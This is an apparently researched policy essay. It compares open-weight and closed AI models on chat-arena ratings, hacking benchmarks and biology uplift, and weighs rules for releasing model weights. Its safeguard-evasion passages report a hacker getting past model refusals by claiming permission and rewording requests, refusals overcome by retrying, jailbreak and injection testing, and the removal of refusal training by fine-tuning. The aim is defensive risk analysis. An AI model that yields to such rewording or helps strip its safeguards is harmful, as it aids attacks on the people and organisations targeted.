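A few trials have directly measured how much AI models help people with biology tasks, compared with using the internet alone. OpenAI ran an early one in 2024 with 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. With GPT-4, the experts' written answers scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

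Later models have helped more on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval: 2.6 to 6.9 times). The novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

The benefit was much less clear in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with or without language models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the main sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. With so few finishing, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion of the whole sequence.

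The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference, 69% against 55%, fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.6, is also consistent with no benefit.

A model's score on written questions only weakly predicts what a novice can do in the laboratory with its help, so a gap in written scores is limited evidence of a gap in practical help. If even the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, an open-weight model with lower written scores may have been just as useful in the laboratory. Newer models could change that, either by helping novices much more or by helping them equally.

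These trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one would take many more people, because both groups would have help and their results would probably differ less. If 55% of one group and 65% of the other succeeded at a task, researchers would need about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost five times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues had.

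## Do the two gaps agree when the same models are compared?

Chat ratings and hacking results mostly agree when models are far apart in strength. Among the leading models they often disagree, and the size of a chat gap poorly predicts the size of a hacking gap. Open-weight models also seem close to closed ones in chat partly because the gap is measured in rating points. Measured in months, the newest open-weight models trail in chat by at least as much as they do in hacking.

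### Twelve models with both kinds of score

The table compares models' standings on Arena's text board of November 22, 2026 with their results on hacking tests. Some standings are ratings, and others are ranks among the board's 428 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were outside the top fifteen, so their ratings were at most 1,493, the rating of the fifteenth model.

| Model | Text Arena | Hacking result | Time of test and reasoning effort |
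|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 at high effort, 1,496 with no effort label | 46% of CTF-Archive | Spring 2026, maximum |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493 or lower | 71% of CTF-Archive | Spring 2026, extra high |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,493 or lower | 48% of CTF-Archive, 38% on ExploitBench | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1,488 | 32% on ExploitBench, 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | July 2026 |
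| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 1,483 | Level with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges | December 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 20th | 0% of Irregular's attack scenarios | Meta's safety report |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24th | 0% of Irregular's attack scenarios | Google's safety report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47th at high effort | Level with GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 1,458 | 32% of CTF-Archive | Spring 2026, maximum |
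| GPT-5 | 114th at high effort | 73.5% on Cybench | Late 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 124th | 40.0% on Cybench | Late 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 228th | 49.5% on Cybench | Late 2025 |

The two columns sometimes describe slightly different versions of a closed model. Arena's visitors use the public version, with all its safeguards on. For its July tests, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but left every model's refusal training in place. The hacking column is therefore closer to what a closed model can do, and the arena column is closer to what the public gets.

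Reasoning effort also differs, but it hardly affects the votes. High effort raises the ratings of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 7 points each, enough to win 51% of votes against the same model without it.

### The rank correlation

No single hacking test covers all twelve models, but eight of them can be roughly ranked. Kimi K3.1 Pro is first because it matched Mythos 5. Kimi K3 is second because it beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers about equal to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are next, in that order. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse on the long attack. GPT-5, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking follow in the order of their Cybench scores.

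Spearman's rank correlation compares each model's place in one list with its place in the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two places and *n* is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Opus 4.6 ranks first in chat and third in hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks third in chat and first in hacking, and the last two models swap places. The other four rank the same in both lists. The squared rank differences add up to 10, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.88.

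Among the four models with the highest chat ratings (Opus 4.6, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5), the correlation is only 0.2. A drop like this is expected when a comparison covers a narrower range of ratings (range restriction).

Both correlations are imprecise. With eight models, the 95% interval around 0.88 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.98, and the effective sample is smaller than eight because three of the models come from Moonshot. With four models, a random order would give a correlation of 0.2 or higher 46% of the time, and a perfect match one time in 24.

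The ranking by hacking ability is also partly a judgement. Putting Opus 4.6 ahead of Kimi K3 would raise the two correlations to 0.90 and 0.4. Putting GPT-5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro would lower the first correlation to 0.86. Adding GPT-5.5, which hacks much better than Opus 4.6 but has a lower chat rating, would lower it to between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on GPT-5.5's exact place on the leaderboard.

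Some of the disagreement comes from differences between companies. Google and Meta had the top four places for chat in November, and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although OpenAI's models are among the best at hacking. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro still ranked 20th and 24th for chat, but neither completed any of Irregular's multistage attack scenarios, while Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs, according to scores Epoch AI collected. Part of that difference is because Gemini 3 Pro is several months older than Opus 4.8. But if companies differ this much in how chat skill relates to hacking skill, the gap between an open-weight and a closed model will depend heavily on which companies made them.

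### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, its arena results looked like full parity. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text and outranked the standard version of Opus 4.8. Users preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 well behind the leading models at hacking. On ExploitBench, the leading American models' odds of reaching a given milestone were almost seven times Kimi K3's.

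The model that ranked first in front-end coding was not also the best at writing exploits, even though both tasks involve writing code. Arena voters can judge a web page by looking at it and trying the buttons, but their votes don't test the precise control of computer memory needed to exploit a browser flaw.

The clearest comparison is between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8, because both have a chat ranking and an ExploitBench score. Kimi K3 ranked higher for chat, but Opus 4.8 scored modestly higher on ExploitBench, with 38.1% in CAISI's own test two weeks before the joint test of Kimi K3. The change of setup probably didn't put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's. Kimi K3 trailed the best hacking models by much more.

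That gap may have been smaller for people who could use only the public versions, because those versions of the American models have their outer safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5

On the November board, Opus 4.6 at high effort led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 45 points, so we would expect voters to prefer its answers 56% of the time. On CAISI's ability scale, Opus 4.6 led by 199 points, which means its odds of solving a task are about 3.1 times DeepSeek's.

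Arena points measure results in contests between models, while CAISI's points measure success at tasks, so we can't conclude that the capability gap is four times the chat gap.

If every arena prompt were a CAISI task, and voters picked the model that succeeded or flipped a coin when both succeeded or both failed, the chat gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro would be at most 100 arena points, half of their CAISI gap. The chat gap would be widest on tasks whose difficulty lay halfway between the two models' abilities. Opus 4.6 would solve 64% of those tasks and V4 Pro 36%, so Opus 4.6 would win 64% of the votes.

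The chat gap would shrink on easier tasks. If V4 Pro solved 95% of them, Opus 4.6 would solve 98% and lead by about 12 rating points. The same difference in ability could therefore produce a chat gap anywhere from almost zero to 100 points, and the observed gap of 45 is well within that range.

The 199 points also cover five subjects, only one of which is hacking. On CTF-Archive, Opus 4.6's odds of success were about 1.8 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro trailed by similar ratios on abstract reasoning and on rebuilding software, so hacking wasn't an unusual weakness.

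The comparison with GPT-5.5 weakens the parity inference more. GPT-5.5 could have led V4 Pro by at most 35 points on the November board (a win rate of 55% or less), which is a smaller chat lead than Opus 4.6's. But GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points on CAISI's scale and solved more than twice as much of CTF-Archive, and its hacking lead was much larger than Opus 4.6's.

Chat ratings and hacking scores rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. Voters slightly preferred Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 solved 25 percentage points more of the hacking puzzles. Their chat ratings are close enough that the two could be tied, but a tie would be almost as misleading about their hacking ability.

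### Two models trained further from the same base

Models from different companies differ in almost everything, so a gap between them could have many explanations. Comparing two versions of one model leaves fewer. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the only change was extra post-training. Post-training is the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to carry out tasks. For GLM-5.3, it involved more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power.

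The extra training multiplied the odds of reaching a milestone on ExploitBench by about 3.7, if Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 is comparable with the joint government score for GLM-5.2. Outside testers also found a large improvement. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks of further safety work because it considered the model too capable at hacking to release them immediately, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

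The change in chat rating from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 must have been small. Kimi K3 was the highest-rated Chinese model in late November, at 1,488, so GLM-5.3 can't have been above that. The older GLM-5 was rated 1,454 in March. If GLM-5.2 was rated at least as high as GLM-5, then GLM-5.3 gained at most 34 points, and voters would prefer it to GLM-5.2 no more than 55% of the time.

Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can be compared more exactly because both have chat ratings on the same leaderboard. K3.1 Pro, the further-trained version, solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's exploit test, but its chat rating was 5 points lower, a difference small enough to be noise.

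The chat ratings of Moonshot's models did not improve between July and October, while their hacking ability improved a great deal. Much of that improvement may have come from better coding and longer autonomous work, which everyday chat rarely tests.

In both pairs, a large gain in hacking came with little or no gain in chat rating. This is close to the experiment that the causal view of validity calls for, in which a developer improves a model's hacking and checks whether its chat rating changes. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training covered many skills at once and could have included changes that voters disliked.

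The result also counts against using small chat gaps to argue that open-weight models are *less* dangerous than they look. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro's chat rating was 20 points below Opus 4.6's, but it was probably much better at hacking. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which completed more than twice as many of Irregular's scenario runs as Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive.

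### Two odd pairs on the November board

Some models ranked next to each other on the November board look badly mismatched. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 1,503 and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1,502. A one-point difference is a tie, not a reversal, but it means voters didn't register an improvement that shows up elsewhere.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 Pro had about 161 in the middle of the year. Fable 5.2's lead fits its first places on Arena's coding and agent boards. These results measure general and agentic ability, so they don't establish how much better Fable 5.2 is at hacking, but they do show that two models can tie in everyday chat and differ a lot in multi-step work.

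The other pair is Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B, in 108th place, and GPT-5.2 at high effort, in 109th. CAISI rated GPT-5.2 about as capable overall as GLM-5.2, which it judged probably the best open-weight model in June 2026. GLM-5.3, built on the same base as GLM-5.2, has roughly 750 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as this Gemma model. It would be very surprising if Gemma matched GPT-5.2 at hacking, but Gemma has no comparable hacking score, so the pair isn't a demonstrated reversal.

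GPT-5.2's low rank may reflect its chat style more than Gemma's strength. GPT-5.1 ranked 80th at high effort, 29 places higher. According to Interconnects, GPT-5.2 got mixed reviews outside agentic coding when it came out. But Irregular first saw strong progress on long attack scenarios with GPT-5.2. OpenAI seems to have made a model that was better at long technical work but less pleasant to talk to.

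### The chat gap in months

Researchers usually express the hacking gap in months and the chat gap in rating points, which makes them hard to compare. The chat gap can be converted to months by finding the earliest closed model that rated at least as high as a given open-weight model in the same leaderboard fit, then counting the time between their releases.

Kimi K3 had 1,488 points in November. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored clearly higher, even without high effort. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored close to Kimi K3. A Google model that was probably Gemini 3 Pro had 1,486 points, give or take 4, on Arena's February board, so it is unclear which is ahead. Kimi K3's chat lag was therefore about five months if only a clear lead counts, and about eight if Gemini 3 Pro is treated as level with it.

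| Open-weight model | Released | Earliest closed model at its chat level | Chat lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Several from November 2025, including Opus 4.5 | About 5 months | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on a long attack |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Opus 4.6, or possibly Gemini 3 Pro | 5 to 8 months | About 3 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Opus 4.6, or possibly Gemini 3 Pro | 8 to 11 months | About 4.5 months |

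Kimi K3's hacking lag is a rough estimate. The model did better than GLM-5.2, which was about level with February's Opus 4.6, and worse on ExploitBench than April's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's chat lag assumes that it ranks just above GLM-5, which was 74th on the November board. Closed models from September 2025 were only a few places lower, and treating them as level with DeepSeek V4 Pro would lengthen its lag to about seven months.

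Changes in Arena's method don't seem to explain these results. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in February, March and November. The ratings of five older Moonshot models changed by at most three points between February and Arena's June board, even though Arena began counting a new kind of vote in May.

The chat lag is similar to the hacking lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro and probably longer than the hacking lag for the two Kimi models. On this measure, open-weight models are months behind in both chat and hacking. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3's hacking lag is also within the range of these chat lags.

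The gap looks small in points because chat ratings at the top have risen slowly. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November, was only 24 points above Opus 4.6, which had come out nine months earlier. At less than three points a month, a lag of many months still produces a gap of only a few dozen points. The slow rise also makes the chat lags sensitive to small changes in rating. Five more points would bring Kimi K3.1 Pro up to Kimi K3's level, and a few more could change which closed model counts as the earliest match, shifting the lag by three months.

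Hacking and general capability have risen much faster than chat ratings. GPT-5.5 came out less than three months after Opus 4.6 and scored 261 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means it had 4.5 times the odds of solving a task. An open-weight model five months behind can therefore lose only slightly more than half of its chat battles and still lack an ability the best closed models gained in those five months.

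## What should decisions about releasing model weights rest on?

Nobody can take back a model's weights once people have copied them, so a developer or regulator has to judge the danger before release. They usually do this by comparing the new model with what people can already use. This makes claims of parity attractive, because a model that only matches existing ones seems to add no danger.

### The marginal-risk argument

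*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk of misuse that open-weight models bring, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Its method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models, and looks for evidence that open-weight models add to that risk. The analyst then asks how easily defenders could adapt, and lists the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

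The marginal risk differs by threat. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open-weight models were already producing in large numbers.

An argument for releasing a particular model on these grounds needs four premises:

1. The decision should depend on the risk that the release adds, not on the total risk from AI.
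2. People who might misuse the model can already use other models and tools.
3. The new model would not help them much more than those do.
4. Defences that cope with the existing models would also cope with the new one.

The third premise, the parity claim, is about help with attacks and weapons, so similar chat ratings support it only if ratings track that kind of help. The claim also requires a baseline for comparison, and people often choose the wrong one.

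*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, sets three conditions for counting a risk from open weights as marginal, or additional. The risk must exceed that from closed models, from other technologies (including smaller AI models), and from models whose weights are already public. Under the third condition, the baseline for a new open-weight model is the best earlier one. The gap between open models and the closed frontier matters only for the first condition.

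Chat ratings can be badly misleading on the third condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at exploiting software flaws than its open-weight predecessor, Kimi K3, but its chat rating was slightly lower, which would suggest that its release added nothing.

Parity with a closed model is a weaker argument for release, because the closed model's developer can block misuse. The better the blocking works, the weaker the argument. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies ran more than 1,000 sessions with two closed models. According to Uren, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past them by claiming to have permission and rewording the requests. For that hacker, the closed models were nearly as available as open-weight ones. But the later Opus 4.7 consistently refused in SaferAI's tests.

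Even a sound comparison doesn't settle whether to release a model's weights. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of not releasing it. The framework also can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

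Small increases can also add up. Suppose each new open-weight model is 10% more capable than the last, and reviewers accept any increase below 15%. Ten releases in a row would pass, and the tenth would be 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded the first. Reviewers therefore also need a fixed limit on capability.

The 2024 assessment of hacking risk also needs updating. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used an open-weight model to automate the search for software flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. One attack isn't enough to measure marginal risk, but the 2024 finding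 can't be assumed to hold for current models.

### The gap, the level and the warning time

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how far open-weight models trail the frontier, how capable they are in absolute terms, and how long defenders have to prepare.

An open-weight model can be months behind the best closed model and still cross a danger threshold. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous once it can handle hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours. Suppose also that the best closed model reaches that level today, the best open-weight model is five months behind, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every five months. The best open-weight model can then handle 8-hour tasks today. In five months, it will reach 16 hours and the best closed model will reach 32. The gap will still be five months, or a factor of two, so someone tracking only the gap would miss that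 a seriously dangerous model had become freely available.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In the example, that is at most five months, or three if the closed developer takes two months to give most defenders access. NTIA describes a similar "policymaking runway" for governments, the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones. Restrictions on weights work best before that time runs out.

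A short lag is therefore reassuring in the marginal-risk argument, because the new model offers little that closed models don't, but it also leaves defenders less time to prepare. An open-weight model that matched the frontier on its release day would leave them no time at all, even if its marginal risk relative to closed models were low.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases scrutiny of a release on its capability relative to the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed it. That rule alone would put the example's 16-hour model in a lower tier, because the closed frontier had reached 32 hours. But the framework adds that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can fine-tune the model afterwards, and it proposes explicit triggers for new evaluations.

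### The released model and what others can make of it

Arena visitors rate the assistant as its developer offers it. Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights has to consider what other people could turn them into, including versions without safeguards or with extra training for harmful work.

CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 as released. It wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits in ten tasks without stating a malicious purpose. The safeguards seem to respond more to a request's wording than to the task itself, which may be why SaferAI saw no refusals.

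CAISI tried only prompts, so it calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anyone who runs the weights privately can remove the refusal training. GLM-5.2's good behaviour on the 30 requests is therefore evidence about Z.ai's hosted service and about users who don't modify the model, but not about determined attackers. GLM-5.2 also withstood every public attack CAISI used to try to hijack it with text planted in emails, calendars and documents, which protects the model's users but not the people those users might attack.

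Refusals were an even smaller obstacle in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, and AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI measured the worst case more directly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they trained it further in biology and hacking, aiming to match a skilled attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They never released the modified versions.

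The modified model almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The hacking ability of gpt-oss barely improved. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early.

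OpenAI used an absolute and a relative standard. The absolute standard was its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that even the modified model stayed below that level in both fields. The relative standard was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

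OpenAI gave the rival open-weight models no such extra training, so the comparison probably overstated the modified gpt-oss's lead over them. Correcting for this would strengthen the conclusion that the marginal risk was small. That conclusion could still understate the risk, for example because the training data covered few real-world skills and better supporting software might have brought out more ability.

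The small gain in hacking doesn't generalise to other models. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score by training it further to produce GLM-5.3. A stronger starting model or a better training programme can evidently lead to a much larger gain, so each release needs its own worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to the High level without any single large jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

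### What open release is worth

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, including for security. Attackers breached Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, in an incident involving OpenAI's models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because, according to Axios, guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Guardrails can't reliably distinguish investigators from intruders, so a model that refuses fewer requests is more useful to both.

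Open-weight models let security teams analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company, and adapt a model to detect particular threats. NTIA adds that defenders need lawful access to similar models if they want to imitate attackers realistically. But many developers do their most effective defensive work internally, which limits the benefit of open weights.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as arguing that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger argument in the short run, because a defence helps only those who install it. Over several years, the advantage could shift to defenders who use the same models to fix old software.

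Open weights benefit researchers more clearly. Studying how a model works internally usually requires the weights, and AISI's transparency team depends on them for some of its work. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat, and their filters can block legitimate studies of harmful behaviour. But some research needs more than the weights. Finding out how a bias got into a model, for instance, also requires the training data.

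Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model on their own machines and keep their records private. Small companies can build on a model they couldn't afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million in early 2024 prices. Open weights also let more people decide how a model should behave, and reduce the number of products that would fail together if one closed model had a flaw. But they do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips.

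A small gap in Arena ratings between an open-weight model and the best closed model is reasonable evidence that releasing the weights has a benefit, though it is weak evidence about danger. If voters like the open model's answers almost as much, a hospital that needs privacy can choose it and give up little quality in everyday chat.

### Rules that compare models

European rules already let developers argue that a model is safe because it is similar to another model, but a chat rating wouldn't satisfy the most detailed of those rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. It reduces some duties, including outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

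The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the EU code came out, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, which usually rules out a rival's closed model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest model is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them.

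The developer then has to meet three conditions for each type of risk:

- The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of both general capability and the specific dangerous capability, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

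The second condition prevents the trade-offs that make an arena rating misleading, because a lower mathematics score can't offset a higher hacking score. Developers must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. However, the benchmarks can be "light-weight", so a new model could match its reference on short hacking tasks and still be better at long attacks.

The third condition matters most for open weights. Suppose a company has assessed a closed model and now wants to publish the weights of an identical one. The capabilities are the same, but the company would lose its ability to monitor users and repair safeguards. On a plain reading of the condition, identical scores wouldn't be enough.

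Another, looser clause of the code requires developers to protect their models from theft, but exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible, since thieves gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. But the clause itself doesn't specify how to test for inferiority. If chat ratings were the test, OpenAI could have stopped guarding GPT-5.2 in November 2026, because Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 26B ranked one place above it. Almost nobody would accept that ranking as evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse at hacking.

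The AI Act uses a broader test for the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version in force in July 2026, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

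An arena rating could count as an indicator under such a broad definition, but it would be a poor measure of danger. It might help predict how many users a model will have, which is a separate criterion. The training threshold is also crude. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. Open release doesn't exempt a model from the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

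The code also requires testers to be as skilled as likely misusers at drawing out a model's abilities. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Both requirements suit open-weight releases much better than testing the unmodified assistant does. The code gives withholding the weights at first as one example of a safety measure, and Z.ai did this in August 2026.

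### Z.ai's delay and American testing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and released the weights on August 28, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). The company said the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected, particularly in the later stages of turning a flaw into an attack. Before releasing the weights, it gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions.

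Z.ai publicly cited safety to justify delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer doing so. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), which quotes the researcher, also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and users can undo it. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

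The delay's main value was therefore the time it gave defenders. Two weeks adds only about a tenth to a lag of four to seven months, but Z.ai's partners could use that time to look for flaws with the model before attackers had it. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. How much the delay helped depends on how many of these flaws were fixed before August 28, which Z.ai's count doesn't show.

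American rules were no substitute. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk didn't cover open-weight models in the summer of 2026. In mid-August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. The government did test open-weight models outside that programme, but often too late to affect the release. For example, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, three weeks after the weights came out.

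Evaluators can test a model before its weights are published if the developer first offers it through its own service. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes published preliminary results on its hacking ability before the weights were due. A more useful review would need better access than Moonshot's hosting allowed, and someone with the authority or influence to delay the release if the results were bad.

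### A screening rule based on arena points

Regulators can't test every model thoroughly, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. A regulator could, for example, require dangerous-capability tests only for models within 20 arena points of the leader, on the theory that models further behind can't be close to the most dangerous ones.

In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1,527 points, so the cutoff would have been 1,507. The rule would have exempted every model in this table.

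| Model | Points behind the leader | What direct tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | Solved 46% of CAISI's hard security puzzles |
| GPT-5.5 | At least 34 | Solved 71% of the same puzzles |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 39 | Completed a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | At least 39 | Completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 44 | Matched the closed Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks |
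| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 69 | Solved about 32% of CAISI's puzzles |

It would have exempted every open-weight model and every OpenAI model on the board. It would also have exempted Claude Fable 5.2, which was 25 points behind in chat but ranked first on Arena's own board for agent work.

In practice, a regulator would apply the rule when a model came out, which changes some of the results. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Gemini 4 Carbon may not yet have been on the leaderboard. Measured against Opus 4.6, which scored 1,503, Kimi K3 was only 15 points behind and would have qualified for testing. But this shows another flaw in the rule, which is that a new chat model from Google can exempt a Chinese model from hacking tests even if the Chinese model hasn't changed. By the time Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a newer Google model had raised the score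 needed to qualify, and K3.1 Pro would have been exempt.

Widening the window doesn't fix the problem. On the November board, a 40-point window would have included Kimi K3 but exempted K3.1 Pro, which is better at hacking. A 70-point window would have included DeepSeek V4 Pro along with roughly the top 70 entries, many of which pose no threat, and still missed GPT-5.2, which ranked 109th. Developers could also avoid the tests by keeping a model off the arena or making its answers less appealing.

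Other simple filters are easier to defend. NTIA suggests first using training compute to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, but warns that any compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. A regulator could then give all of those models short tests of hacking and biology, and save long simulated attacks and worst-case training for the ones that score high. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested safety tests for all powerful models.

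### The costs of being wrong

Wrongly skipping a test usually costs far more than running an unnecessary one. Ten full attempts at AISI's 32-step attack with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500 at advertised prices. Staff and test design cost much more, so suppose a full evaluation costs $1 million and the harm it might prevent is $1 billion. Testing is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing that harm. The $1 million and $1 billion figures are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to justify exempting a model from testing because voters preferred another model's answers.

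Decisions to restrict a release are harder, because errors in either direction can do serious harm. One error is false parity, the belief that open-weight models are as dangerous as the closed frontier when they are well behind. A government that believes this may ban models that would mainly have helped hospitals, researchers and security teams. Or it may conclude that dangerous capabilities are already publicly available and allow the release of the first open-weight model that does match the frontier.

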